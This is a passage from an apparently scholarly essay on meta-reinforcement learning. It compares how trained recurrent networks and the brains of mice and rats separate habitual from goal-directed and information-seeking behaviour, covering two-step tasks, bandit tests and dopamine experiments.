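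Recordings from the mice are more direct evidence of planning than their choices are. Akam and his co-authors imaged 2,385 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, in four mice. The activity predicted which place a choice would lead to and reflected whether the mouse then arrived there. When the researchers used light to interfere with the region, the mice made less use of the transitions they had seen, but rewards still made them repeat choices. This is evidence that the mice separately predict where an action leads, which the latent-state player doesn't do.

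The remedy works less well for networks that train on the reversals. Such a network could infer two hidden facts instead of one. Let *q* be the belief that A currently leads mainly to red. If the two kinds of reversal are independent, the planner's value for A minus its value for B becomes

0.48 (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A is better when *p* and *q* are both above 0.5 or both below it, and otherwise B is better. The task now has four latent states, defined by which place is better and which way the transitions run, and each has one correct choice. A network could learn these four answers as a table, just as the original latent-state player learns two. Akam and colleagues foresaw this in 2015 and noted that the necessary states would be much more complicated, because they depend on combinations of where rewards have occurred and which options led where. This makes the strategy harder to learn, but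 a network with enough training might still learn it.

Some versions of the two-step task make it easier to appear model-based without planning. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), the researchers trained networks on a version with reversing transitions. They gave the networks an input showing the current direction of the transitions, so that model-based and model-free strategies would again produce the classic patterns of stay probabilities. The input also removes half of the inference. A network could learn one fixed rule for each setting of the input and never have to work out where an option leads.

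### When does inference count as a model?

Those who regard the networks as model-based can reply that inferring a latent state already requires a model. The latent-state player's updates depend on how often each place gives a reward, on only one place being good at a time, and on how often the places swap. Akam and colleagues accept much of this. They call the latent state "a form of world model" that lets a player approximate planning without the computation needed to simulate outcomes, and they see model-based and model-free learning as closer to a spectrum than a strict division.

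Akam and colleagues still see an important difference between the latent-state player and a planner, because the latent-state player's model does not cover the effects of its own actions. It has learned to choose A when red is better, but has no separate record that A leads to red. They compare it to a commuter who has learned which route works best at rush hour and which at other times, and so only has to check the time. They think this resembles habit, because past reward has strengthened the response to each situation, although the situation is inferred rather than visible.

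Planning in the strict sense is easier to recognise when researchers build it in. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a network trained with meta-RL can choose physical or "mental" actions. A mental action carries a small reward penalty and leaves the world unchanged. It calls a separate module, which can, for example, simulate a future action, and the result becomes part of the network's next input. The record of the network's actions therefore shows whether it simulated anything before it acted. But the researchers supplied the simulator, so reward training only had to teach the network when to use it. The stronger reading of the two-step results is that reward training also produced the ability to look ahead.

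Both sides can agree that the networks infer which place is better and choose accordingly. They disagree about whether the networks also know where each option leads, in a form they could use apart from the rule. This knowledge would not change any choice with fixed transitions, but it would matter if the transitions changed in a way that training had not covered. Wang and colleagues used the same transitions in training and at test, so their results can't show whether the networks have this knowledge.

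Reversing the transitions for a network trained in 2018 would help test whether it tracks where its actions lead. If it kept to its old rule, it would get only 0.26 rewards per trial even if it always identified the better place, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. Recovery within the episode would be strong evidence that it tracks where its actions lead. Failure would be less informative, because a planner that stored the transitions in its frozen weights would fail too.

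For a network that trains on reversals, a fairer test would leave one of the four combinations out of training, such as blue being better while the transitions are reversed, and present it only at test. A table learned from the other three would have no entry for this case, but a network that combines beliefs about the places and the transitions could still work out the right choice.

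## What would separate goal-directed from habitual information-seeking?

In the devaluation experiment, researchers spoil a food and then check whether a rat still presses the lever that used to deliver it. They could test information-seeking in much the same way. If an agent gives up reward to learn something, researchers can make that information useless and check whether the agent still gives up reward to get it.

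Separating goal-directed from habitual information-seeking requires a task in which getting information means giving up reward. Harlow's task would meet this requirement only if the safe object described earlier were added, and in the networks' version of the two-step task, every choice is equally informative. The eleven-armed bandit is a better starting point because the trained networks gave up reward on the first trial to pull arm 11, whose payout identifies the one arm that pays 5 instead of 1. They then pulled the arm that pays 5 on the remaining four trials.

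If that behaviour is a habit, the network should repeat the same routine after the reasons for it are gone. The table compares the routine with the best available plan after four changes to the task. The figures are average undiscounted total rewards per episode.

| Change | Usual routine | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.55 | 20.55 |
| The agent learns the best arm before it starts | 20.55 | 25 |
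| The episode ends after one trial | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| The best arm now pays nothing | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| The informative arm swaps places with arm 4 | 7 to 9 | 20.55 |

### Four tests

Suppose a light marks the best arm before the first pull. A goal-directed agent that understands the light pulls that arm five times. A habitual agent still pulls arm 11 first, which loses 4.45 units of reward on average. A network that had trained with the light would go straight to the lit arm, because that earned more during training. Researchers could also identify the best arm without adding a new input, by forcing the network to pull it first and giving the network its reward of 5. But a network that repeats whichever pull has just earned 5 would pass this version.

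If the episode ends early, the agent can't use what arm 11 reveals. With one trial left, a goal-directed agent takes an ordinary arm, which yields more on average, while a habitual agent still pulls arm 11. With two trials left, arm 11 is worth pulling, with an expected total reward of 5.55 against 3.2 for searching blindly. The test requires the agent to have information about the episode's length, and a network trained only on five-trial episodes has no basis for predicting a shorter one. If its training included both one-trial and five-trial episodes, with a signal for the length, the outer loop would teach it to pull arm 11 only in the long ones.

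Making the outcome worthless is closest to the original devaluation test and the hardest to arrange. Food has a taste and a smell, so a rat can recognise it as the same food after it has lost its value. The bandit networks receive only a number, so a reward of 0 is a different outcome from a reward of 5. Researchers would have to give the outcome an identity separate from its value. For example, the best arm could deliver a gold token that is normally worth 5. Before an episode, with no arms present, the network would receive a gold token along with a reward of 0.

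A goal-directed agent would then pull an ordinary arm at random, keep pulling it if it yields 1, and switch if it delivers the gold token. This earns 4.9 on average. A habitual agent would start with arm 11 and go on to collect worthless tokens. An intermediate agent might pull arm 11 out of habit but use what it learns to avoid the gold token, which would earn 4.55. The first pull therefore measures whether the agent seeks information habitually, and the later pulls measure how it uses what it finds. A network trained with tokens of varying worth would presumably learn to skip arm 11 whenever the gold token was worth nothing.

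Moving the informative arm tests whether the agent pulls arm 11 because of what it reveals or because of where it is. A goal-directed agent follows the informative arm if something marks it, such as a colour. A habitual agent still pulls position 11, which is now an ordinary arm and usually pays 1. In training, a payout of 1 from that position always meant that arm 10 was best, so the agent then pulls arm 10, which is usually wrong. A network trained with the informative arm in varying positions would learn to pull whichever arm had the mark.

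No published study seems to have run any of these four tests on networks trained on Harlow's task or the two-step task, although a small check could easily go unreported. The tests would also be hard to interpret. A frozen network learns about a change only through its inputs, and training has fixed how it responds to them. If training never included the change, a network that fails may have had no way to detect it. If training did include the change, a network that passes may have learned a separate response to the inputs that signal it.

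Researchers could separate goal-directed from habitual information-seeking by training the network on two parts of the problem separately, then testing it on the combination. In some episodes, the network would make simple choices with no informative arm and learn that a token can lose its worth. In others, it would learn to use the informative arm while every token kept its worth. The test would then present the informative arm together with a worthless token for the first time. If the network skipped the arm, it could not be repeating a response learned for that combination, because training never included it.

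### A fixed network that adapts

The outer loop is model-free, and once it ends, the network is a fixed function that takes the history of an episode so far and gives a probability for each action. Described this way, it looks like a very large set of habits, with the history as the situation and the action as the response that past reward has strengthened.

Within an episode, however, the same network adapts. When the better place in the two-step task changes, the network usually changes its choices within a few trials. So its behaviour looks fixed over many episodes but flexible within one, and "habit" can refer to either level.

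Harlow's task is simple enough for the fixed description to seem complete, because a one-line rule, win-stay, lose-shift, covers every trial after the first.

In the two-step task, by contrast, the number of possible histories grows eightfold with each trial, because each trial has two possible first choices, two places and two outcomes. An episode lasts 100 trials, but after seven there are about 2.1 million possible histories, more than the one million trials on which each of the 2018 networks trained. A network could not have learned a separate response to each history, so it has to treat many of them as equivalent.

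The latent-state player shows how far this compression can go. It ignores its own first choice and treats a reward in red the same as a failure in blue, which reduces the eight events to two. Between trials, it remembers only its belief about which place is better. After compression, choice in the two-step task also follows a one-line rule, and most of the computation goes into maintaining the belief that the rule uses.

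*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* gives an example of such compression. Its network chose between snack foods after taking noisy samples of how good each one was, with a small penalty per sample. An ideal decision-maker needs to track only the average for each item, how certain that average is, and which item it is currently sampling. The researchers could decode all of these almost perfectly from the network's activity. The network had also largely discarded the order of the samples, which is irrelevant to the choice: sampling the left item and then the right one led to roughly the same activity as the reverse order, if the samples had the same values.

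### Is the result a habit?

The best reason to call the trained network's behaviour a habit is that it arose from reward strengthening responses to situations, as in the older psychological theories. Nothing in the frozen network tracks whether the reward is still valuable. The reward input indicates which arm is delivering reward, and the network would respond to that input in the same way if the researchers stopped caring about the score. The network could also be using a stored response to go from belief to action, as the latent-state player does.

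One objection is that this argument would make every program with fixed code habitual, however it worked, because any such program is a function from histories to actions. A chess program that searches millions of positions before each move always gives the same move for the same position and settings, yet it is a standard example of planning. Training a network on reward doesn't necessarily make it habitual either, because that training could in principle produce a network that looks ahead.

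The two-step networks also satisfy something like one part of the definition of goal-directed action, because they switch their first choice when the places swap. A habit in the older sense would take much longer to change. The other part concerns the value of the outcome, which training held constant and nobody seems to have varied at test.

In *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) note that language models solve unfamiliar mathematics and coding problems after trial-and-error training, training they describe as "habit-based". They take this success as a reason to reconsider the traditional division between habits and goals. But if "habit" covers solving an unfamiliar mathematics problem, the term no longer serves its original purpose of predicting whether behaviour will persist once its outcome is worthless.

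The same network may be goal-directed about whatever varied in training and habitual about whatever stayed the same, so it is more useful to ask about one change at a time. On the evidence so far, the two-step networks adjust when the reward's location changes. It is unknown whether they would adjust if the reward's value changed, or if the options led somewhere different.

### Information that comes too late

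Several experiments with other tasks come close to the four tests. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied how the length of an episode affects whether a network learns to explore. In their bandit, one arm always gave a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward was fixed within an episode but varied between episodes around −1, so this arm was usually worse but occasionally much better. An agent could find out which arm was better only by pulling the second one, which usually gave a negative reward.

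Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of exploratory pulls for different episode lengths and levels of noise. When episodes were short or the payouts noisy, the best number was often zero. Trained networks closely matched these calculations. Where exploring didn't increase reward on average, reward training taught the networks not to seek information, so they always chose the sure arm, even in episodes where the other arm would have been better.

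The boundary between exploring and never exploring was sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights on a task just inside the region where exploring was the better strategy. Some networks explored and learned, while others never pulled the uncertain arm. The task and reward were the same for all of them, so whether a network seeks information can depend on its random starting weights, even where exploring would earn more. Away from the boundary, all the networks behaved alike.

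In a second task, networks moved around a grid with a small reward at a fixed place and larger ones at places that varied between episodes. Networks trained on short episodes walked straight to the small reward, while those trained on long episodes searched for the larger rewards first. When Lange and Sprekeler changed the episode length at test, the networks did worse the further the new length was from the training length, as one would expect if the amount of exploring were partly a fixed response.

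The networks did take some account of the time left, however. When too little time remained to reach the goal they had been using, they turned to the nearer, smaller reward. But this adjustment affects how a network collects a reward it already knows about. To test information-seeking, the network would have to face the time limit before it starts searching.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) provides such a test with the Horizon Task. Participants make four forced choices before either one or six free ones. The forced choices can show one option three times and the other only once, so picking the less familiar option on the first free choice counts as directed exploration. Like people, the networks did this more often when six free choices remained than when only one did. They therefore passed the test of whether information-seeking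 falls when the episode ends early.

But the networks had trained on games of both lengths, so they may have learned one response for short games and another for long ones. The result shows that reward training can make exploration depend on whether the information will be useful, but not whether a network would generalise this to a new length or signal.

Binz and Schulz also limited the complexity of their networks, measured by the number of bits needed to store the weights. The more bits a network had, the more its directed exploration increased with the length of the game. An earlier study of 147 people aged 12 to 28 found that the same effect grew with age, although the effect in the networks was only about half as large. Taking the time left into account seems to require extra capacity, and a network trained under a tight limit might explore by a cruder rule.

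### Information that cannot help

Information is also useless if the agent's choices have no effect. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe networks trained on an "observe or bet" task that varies how much effect those choices have. On each trial, the agent can observe which option pays, without collecting a reward, or bet on an option, without seeing the result. Each block of trials has a fixed probability that the program replaces the agent's bet with a random one. If the program replaces every bet, observing wastes a trial because the agent can't act on what it learns.

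*Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, by Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield, reports that networks trained on reward alone did not learn to adjust how much they observed according to how much control they had. Networks with one additional output, trained to predict how much control the network had, did learn this and behaved much like people on the task. According to the paper, the networks could solve the task only when designed to predict mismatches between intended and actual actions.

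The predictions above assumed that a network trained on a manipulation would learn to handle it. These networks are an important exception, because they were trained on all levels of control and still kept seeking information they could not use. Better training settings might have corrected this, but the result suggests that reward can be too weak a signal to teach a network when information is worth having, even if the right behaviour would earn more of it.

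### Two networks, one simple and one flexible

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, come closest to producing a habit in a network that researchers can then test. Their agent consists of two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. A default network proposes probabilities for the actions, and a control network can override them. Training maximises

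reward − λ × (complexity of the default network + difference between the two networks' choices)

The constant λ sets the weight of the two penalties. The complexity penalty adds noise to the default network, so that the network keeps only patterns that are often useful. The other penalty discourages the control network from departing from the default.

On the two-step task with signalled reversals of the transitions, the control network's choices could look model-based while the default network's looked model-free. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, behaviour looked less model-based. But the clean division between the networks appeared only under "carefully-chosen" settings. Across much of the range they explored, either network could look model-based, model-free or simply repetitive.

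Another of their simulations resembles a classic test of habits in animals. The agent first received a reward only when it performed a particular action, and later received it whether or not it acted. The action had become pointless, so a goal-directed agent should stop. The longer the agent had trained under the original arrangement, the more slowly it gave the action up, as happens in animals. Over long training, the default network had learned to copy the rewarded action, and the penalty then discouraged the control network from choosing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect.

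This simulation shows how a habit could form, but it differs from the four tests in two ways. The action brought reward directly, without providing information, and the adjustment seems to have relied on continued training under the penalty, whereas the Harlow and two-step networks had to adapt with frozen weights. The habit arose from penalties that the researchers added to the reward. The same design could be used for a task in which gathering information means giving up reward. After long training on the eleven-armed bandit, the default network might come to favour arm 11, and researchers could then measure how long the two networks kept pulling it once the best arm was known.

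### Paying to think

An agent can also spend time working out an answer from information it already has. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave a meta-RL network the option of simulating a path before moving. The network had 20 seconds in a small maze to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. Each step took 400 milliseconds. A simulation of up to eight steps brought in no outside information and carried no penalty except the 120 milliseconds it took.

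The network learned when the simulations were worth running. It ran more of them when it was far from the goal and at the start of a new route, and 94 people who played the same game also thought for longer in those situations. The match for individual decisions was modest, with a correlation of about 0.19 between people's thinking time and the network's probability of simulating. The correlation fell to 0.07 when Jensen and colleagues took distance to the goal into account.

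The network collected less reward when the researchers prevented the simulations, and it also did worse when they kept the number of simulations the same but shuffled their timing. After simulating a path, the network became more likely to take its first step if the path had reached the goal, and less likely if it had missed. A routine that ran simulations without using their content would not show this difference.

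Jensen and colleagues also found that the network was less likely to simulate again after a successful simulation than after a failed one. This is close to the test of giving the answer in advance, since the network tends to stop simulating once it has a route. But training could have taught this pattern directly, because the network encountered both outcomes millions of times. Researchers could test whether the stopping is goal-directed or habitual by supplying a route from outside, in a form the network had not trained on, and seeing whether it stopped simulating.

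Jensen and colleagues built in the option of simulating and trained the network to predict its next location and the goal's position, so this ability did not come from reward alone. The predictions supplied the model for the simulations, and training on reward taught the network when to run them.

### People and networks on the same bandit

In a restless bandit, the arms' payouts drift over time, so information about an arm the player hasn't tried for a while goes out of date. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, compared people and networks on a four-armed version with 300 trials. They tried 24 network designs and chose the one that performed best, an LSTM with noise in its computations. Thirty networks of this design then played the same problems as 31 men from an earlier study.

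The people and the networks did about equally well, but the people switched arms on about 31.5% of trials and the networks on 14.5%. Tuzsus and colleagues fitted a model that gives each arm a bonus for uncertainty and includes a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The bonus was positive for people, so they favoured arms they knew less about, and slightly negative for the networks. The networks also had a considerably stronger tendency to repeat choices, and they switched mainly after low rewards.

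Reward training therefore produced networks that didn't use directed exploration but still performed as well as people on a task where exploring is useful. This counts against the idea that reward training generally leads to information-seeking. Tuzsus and colleagues caution that other designs or training settings might have produced directed exploration. They also note that the restless bandit doesn't separate reward from uncertainty as well as the Horizon Task, because players tend to know less about the arms that have given low rewards.

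The strong repetition is puzzling because Moskovitz and colleagues found that agents trained only to maximise reward on a drifting two-armed bandit showed no tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. That tendency appeared only in agents with an added default network. The designs, tasks and statistical models all differ, so it is unclear which of them explains the different results. Reward training does not reliably produce or prevent this kind of repetition.

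Tuzsus and colleagues interpret people's extra exploration as a sign that they value information for its own sake, since it brought them no more reward than the networks earned. That inference is weak, because people may have explored to earn more and gained less than they expected, or their exploration may have made up for losses elsewhere. A positive uncertainty bonus describes which arms they chose but doesn't explain why they chose them.

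## Is reward alone enough, in networks and in brains?

Some networks trained on reward learned to give up reward for information, while others did not, even on tasks where exploring would have helped. Where training succeeded, the researchers had supplied other things besides reward. Theories of the brain also differ on the role of reward. In the 2018 theory, dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex with a reward signal, while in a rival account the cortex learns mainly by predicting what will happen next.

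### What the simulations supplied besides reward

Training on reward can build a learning procedure only if that procedure earns more reward on the training tasks. For example, Wang and colleagues trained networks that learned faster when the chances of reward kept changing. The options in training gave a reward 25% or 75% of the time while the chances were stable, and always or never while they were changing quickly. The simulation was based on an experiment by Behrens and colleagues, whose own statistical model assumed no link between how fast the chances changed and how extreme they were. Without that link, a player gains less by adjusting how fast it learns. Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks trained without the link, so their result did not depend on it. But in every simulation, the researchers chose which facts varied between episodes, and so what was worth finding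 out.

The networks also received reward as an input, separately from its use as a training score, and performed at chance without that input. According to the 2018 paper, the effect emerges only when a network's inputs carry information about recent actions and rewards and its activity can hold that information long enough. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why a fast learning procedure would arise in the circuit through the dorsal prefrontal cortex but perhaps not in similar circuits through the areas for movement and touch.

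The networks are also trained with a bonus for varied choices. In their 2025 experiments, Kuo and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.01 to 0.05 on two-armed bandits, 0.3 on a task in which the agent gives up reward to listen for a tiger, and 0.3 to 0.5 on their version of the eleven-armed bandit, which also had ten times as many training updates as any other task. Rewards differ in size between these tasks, so the weights are not strictly comparable. Still, the push towards random action was strongest on the tasks where the networks had to give up reward to get information.

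The training algorithm also adds something beyond reward. Backpropagation computes a separate adjustment for every connection, even when the connection's effect on reward came many steps later. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, describe backpropagation as nonbiological. In the theory, dopamine broadcasts one prediction error to the whole prefrontal network, so a brain would need some other way to work out which connections to credit.

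### Training a network's memory to predict

In an ordinary meta-RL network, reward has to teach the network both what to remember and how to act. Kuo and colleagues separated the two jobs. In their design, a recurrent network learns to predict the next observation and the next reward, and condenses what it knows into a short summary. A second, smaller network reads the summary and learns from reward which actions to take. The reward training never adjusts the memory. At each step, the memory's own training maximises

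log p(next observation) + log p(next reward) − 0.01 × D

Here p is the probability the network gave to what then happened, and D measures how far its belief has moved since the previous step. The first two terms push the memory to keep whatever helps it predict. The last discourages the network from changing its belief without good reason.

Kuo and colleagues compared this design with a reward-only network of matching size on six kinds of task: the two-armed bandit, bandits whose arms switch between good and bad, the Tiger task with either a stationary or a moving tiger, the eleven-armed bandit, and a task in which a cart looks for a hidden goal on a track.

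In the Tiger task, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can listen instead, for a reward of −1. The sound comes from the tiger's side 80% of the time in the easier version and 70% in the harder one. In the harder version, two sounds from the same side raise the probability of identifying the treasure door to 0.845, but opening it would still give an average reward of about −7. A third sound from that side raises the probability to 0.927 and the average reward to about 2. If the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides at every step, older sounds become less reliable.

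Both kinds of network came close to the best possible score on the two-armed bandits, the easier Tiger tasks and the cart. On the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moved and the sounds were correct 70% of the time, only the predictive network did. The reward-only network also fell short on the eleven-armed bandit, where it did not consistently use the informative arm. Getting information means giving up some reward in both tasks, but this is also true of the easier Tiger tasks, where the reward-only network scored close to the best possible.

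Wang and colleagues' 2016 network solved the eleven-armed bandit when trained on reward alone, so reward-only training can succeed at this kind of task. That network differed from the 2025 networks in having a separate input for each possible payout and in using LSTM units instead of plain recurrent units. It is unclear which difference mattered more.

Following Mikulik and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues trained small networks to translate the agents' activity into the ideal belief and back. Translating activity into belief was an easy test. On the two-armed bandit, even an untrained memory did well, probably because it kept a jumbled record of everything that had happened, from which a good translator could work out the belief. Translating belief into activity is harder because it works only if the activity holds little besides the belief. By this measure, the predictive network's summary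 was closer to the ideal belief than the reward-only network's on every task. Training the predictive network's memory on reward as well did not consistently bring its summary closer.

This caution also applies to experiments on animals. Decoding a value or a belief from recorded brain activity shows that the information is there, but not that training put it there.

Kuo and colleagues also tested how well the networks coped with change. They trained networks on the moving tiger with sounds that were 70% accurate, then tested them with sounds that were 80% accurate. The predictive network scored −15.9 on average and the reward-only network −25.6. With the discounting the paper describes, an agent that listened on all 30 steps of an episode and never opened a door would score about −15.7. The predictive network's advantage may therefore come largely from not opening doors too soon, which is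 sensible but is weak evidence that it used the sounds well. A second test is better evidence. The networks first trained on eleven-armed bandits whose best arm was always one of the first five, then on bandits whose best arm was one of the other five. The predictive network learned the new version considerably faster.

The predictive objective does not reinforce informative actions. It trains the memory on whatever the network's actions happen to reveal, and the network still learns from reward to give up immediate reward for information. Prediction seems to help by making that information usable, which makes it worth the lost reward.

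### Slow and fast learning in mice

Hattori and colleagues looked for the theory's two kinds of learning in mice. The mice, with their heads held still, licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, a drop became available at one spout with a probability of 0.6 and at the other with a probability of 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175), and these probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to use their recent rewards to choose the spout more likely to have water.

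The same group trained networks on the task, changing the weights only between sessions of 500 trials. These networks had plain recurrent units, so meta-RL does not need the LSTM's special memory. Each drop stayed on its spout until the mouse took it, so a spout that a mouse had ignored for *n* trials held a drop with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(*n*+1), where *p* is the chance of gaining one on each trial. After eight trials, this is 0.61 for the poorer spout, slightly better than the 0.6 for a richer spout that the mouse has just visited. The networks learned to exploit this by tending to alternate between spouts, whatever the last outcome, whereas the mice mostly chose the spout with the higher chance of gaining a drop.

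The main experiment concerned plasticity, the changes in the strength of connections between neurons. Hattori and colleagues made neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, produce a protein that, under blue light, blocks new strengthening of connections but leaves existing ones as they are. In five mice, they switched on the light for three seconds after every choice during 30 training sessions. Five control mice received the same light but lacked the protein. The two groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the treated mice learned more slowly to choose the richer side and to use their recent rewards.

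The researchers then trained another five mice to expert level before using the light on alternate days. Blocking plasticity now had no detectable effect, although the mice still adjusted their choices from trial to trial. But silencing the region's activity largely eliminated the influence of past rewards on the next choice. The mice instead relied on a habitual preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days.

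These results support the theory's central claim about brains, that changes in connections build a procedure that then runs in the neurons' activity. However, the light did not rule out every kind of plasticity, as Hattori and colleagues acknowledge. Also, although the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced through most of the pause between trials, past rewards influenced the mice's choices again on the following trials. Some of the memory of those rewards must therefore be elsewhere, or in a form that survives a pause in activity. The theory can accommodate this because it treats almost the whole prefrontal cortex and its connected regions as one network, but the experiment did not locate the memory.

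The experiment also doesn't show what signal trained the connections. Whether the cortex learned from dopamine or by predicting its next input, it would need plasticity during training and could then work without it.

### Dopamine at the moment of reward

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, addressed this question more directly by changing dopamine activity in mice trained on a two-step task. Choosing left or right led to one of two ports, upper or lower, 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, and these probabilities never changed. Usually one port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, but occasionally both gave it on 50% for a stretch.

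The researchers first tried to work out the strategy of 18 mice from 181,323 trials. Reward after a common transition made the mice repeat their first choice, and reward after a rare one made them switch, but the type of transition made little difference after a failure. A planning model and a latent-state model both fitted this pattern once rewards counted for more than failures, so the researchers could not tell from the choices alone which strategy the mice used.

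Dopamine activity provided further evidence. After a mouse got water at the upper port, its dopamine response was weaker if it arrived at the lower port on the next trial. This fits a latent-state agent, or a planner that uses the same belief, but not a planner that stores a separate value for each port.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven other mice. Activation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice. Activation at the outcome, when the natural response to reward is largest, did not change the next choice. They calculated that the data were about 21 times more likely if the activation had no effect than if it worked like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome in another group also made no difference, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of no effect. In separate tests, mice poked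 a port to receive the same activation, and the same inhibition discouraged the action just before it. The manipulations evidently worked, but they did not substitute for reward in this task.

To explain this, the researchers built a model with two parts. A recurrent network, representing the prefrontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. A simpler network, representing the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that include the striatum), learned values and actions from reward prediction errors. With all weights frozen, the model produced the interaction between reward and transition that usually counts as a sign of planning. Yet it never predicted where a choice would lead before making it, because it used the cortex's predictions only to adjust the cortex's weights during training.

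The recurrent part learned to carry its estimate of which port was better through the whole trial. At the first choice, this estimate does not help predict the next observation, but the network needs it a few steps later to predict whether water will come. Reward training builds memory in DeepMind's networks similarly, by crediting stored information for the reward it later helps earn. Since knowing which port is better in this task helps both to predict outcomes and to earn reward, either kind of training could lead a network to track it.

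### Does dopamine tell the cortex about reward?

The model also explains why the timing of the light mattered. In the simulation, a prediction error strengthens the action just before it in the situation where it occurred. A prediction error after the first choice strengthens that choice, while one at the outcome strengthens the tendency to poke the lit upper or lower port, which does not affect the next choice between left and right.

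Wang and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that dopamine might have a dual role, in which it also carries information about recent reward into the prefrontal network's activity. A network with frozen weights reproduced the shifts in preference that Stopper and colleagues had caused in rats. If dopamine did this in Blanco-Pozo's mice, a burst at the outcome would have been evidence that the port they had just visited was the better one. The mice would then have favoured the first choice that usually leads to that port, but they did not.

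The result does not refute meta-RL, because the theory needs only some input that correlates with reward. Wang and colleagues note that the taste of juice would be enough. The mice heard a sound announcing the outcome at the moment the light came on, and then either got water or didn't, so they had better evidence of the outcome than their dopamine. The researchers had replaced the simulated network's reward input with the prediction error, so it had no other evidence. A brain might use dopamine as evidence of the outcome when nothing else is available, but there is no sign that it does so on this task.

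The dual-role explanation is no longer needed for Stopper's rats either. In that experiment, the outcome followed a lever press, so an artificial prediction error could strengthen or weaken the press directly, as it did for the mice's first choice. The same reasoning applies to a visual task in *Dopaminergic and prefrontal basis of learning from sensory confidence*, in which mice's dopamine activity after the outcome did influence their later choices. An account in which dopamine acts only by changing connections fits all three experiments, while the dual-role account needs an explanation for why the news of reward had no effect in one of them.

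### Rats that learned when to leave

In a more recent experiment, prefrontal activity changed as animals learned a rule. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained four rats in a maze with three patches, each with two food ports. A port's baseline chance of reward was 20%, 50% or 80%. For the first week or two, the rats only had to find the best patch. Then the researchers added a rule that each move between a patch's two ports lowered their chance of giving food, and leaving for another patch restored it.

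At first, the rats stayed in a patch until the food ran low. By the fifth to seventh day under the rule, they often left the best patch for a single visit to a poorer one and then returned, even when the poorer one had just given them food. Sun and colleagues fitted a model to the choices to estimate the depletion factor each rat expected. The estimate fell from near 1, which means no depletion, to near the true value of 0.8.

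The experiment shows that the animals take future reward into account, but not that they value information. The short visits resemble information-seeking because the rat gives up likely food now and gains more later. But the later gain comes from the patch refilling, so the rat would benefit even if it learned nothing from the visit.

The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and estimated from their activity how strongly a rat was inclined to leave its patch. On the first day under the rule, food reduced this inclination. Late in training, the inclination rose even after food, as it would if the rat expected the patch to run down. In three of the four rats, it also fell sharply when the rat re-entered a patch it had left, before the rat could see whether there was food. The strength of value signals in single neurons stayed about the same, so the change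 was in how the population's activity evolved over time.

This agrees with the theory's claim that experience reshapes the activity that does the learning, and it is reassuring that Sun and colleagues built their estimates without the trials on which rats changed patch. But they did not interfere with the cortex or measure its connections, and they excluded a fifth rat because it had trained differently and the behavioural model fitted it poorly. The rats also learned only one new rule over about a week, far less variety than in the long series of tasks that the theory describes. These changes could occur in a cortex trained by reward or in one trained to predict when food will appear.

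The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks and recordings. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a network trained by meta-RL reproduced activity patterns recorded in macaque orbitofrontal cortex. Such a match suggests that the network and the cortex solve the task similarly, but networks trained on different objectives can arrive at similar solutions.

### Where the two accounts differ

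Wang and colleagues predicted in 2018 that inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, would remove the influence of task structure on dopamine signals. They cited a 2011 experiment by Takahashi and colleagues in which the effect of expectation on dopamine neurons' firing depended on the orbitofrontal cortex.

*Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty* (Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida, 2018), published at about the same time as the theory, compared a task in which reward always follows a cue with one in which it follows 90% of the time. In the second task, an animal still waiting for its reward cannot be sure that one is coming. The study found that the medial prefrontal cortex influences dopamine prediction errors under this uncertainty. In the visual task with mice, inactivating the medial prefrontal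 cortex before the outcome strengthened learning from it. This makes sense if the region supplies the expectation that dopamine neurons compare with the outcome, because a mouse that expects less is more surprised by a reward.

But the rival account predicts this too. In Blanco-Pozo's model, the basal ganglia estimate value from the cortex's activity, so inactivating the cortex would remove the hidden state from the prediction error. Both accounts also fit results, such as those of Qian and colleagues, in which dopamine reflects an animal's beliefs about the task.

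The other prediction was that interfering with brief dopamine signals during initial training should disrupt the development of model-based behaviour on tasks like the two-step task and Harlow's. None of these experiments tested this. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine only in trained mice, and Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity without manipulating dopamine. Even if the interference did disrupt model-based behaviour, the result would be hard to interpret, because in the rival model the basal ganglia also need dopamine to learn which action suits each hidden state. Without dopamine, the cortex in that model would still work out which port was better, but the mouse would not learn to choose it. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to record from the cortex as well as observe the mouse's choices.

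| Manipulation | If reward trains the cortex | If prediction trains the cortex | Result |
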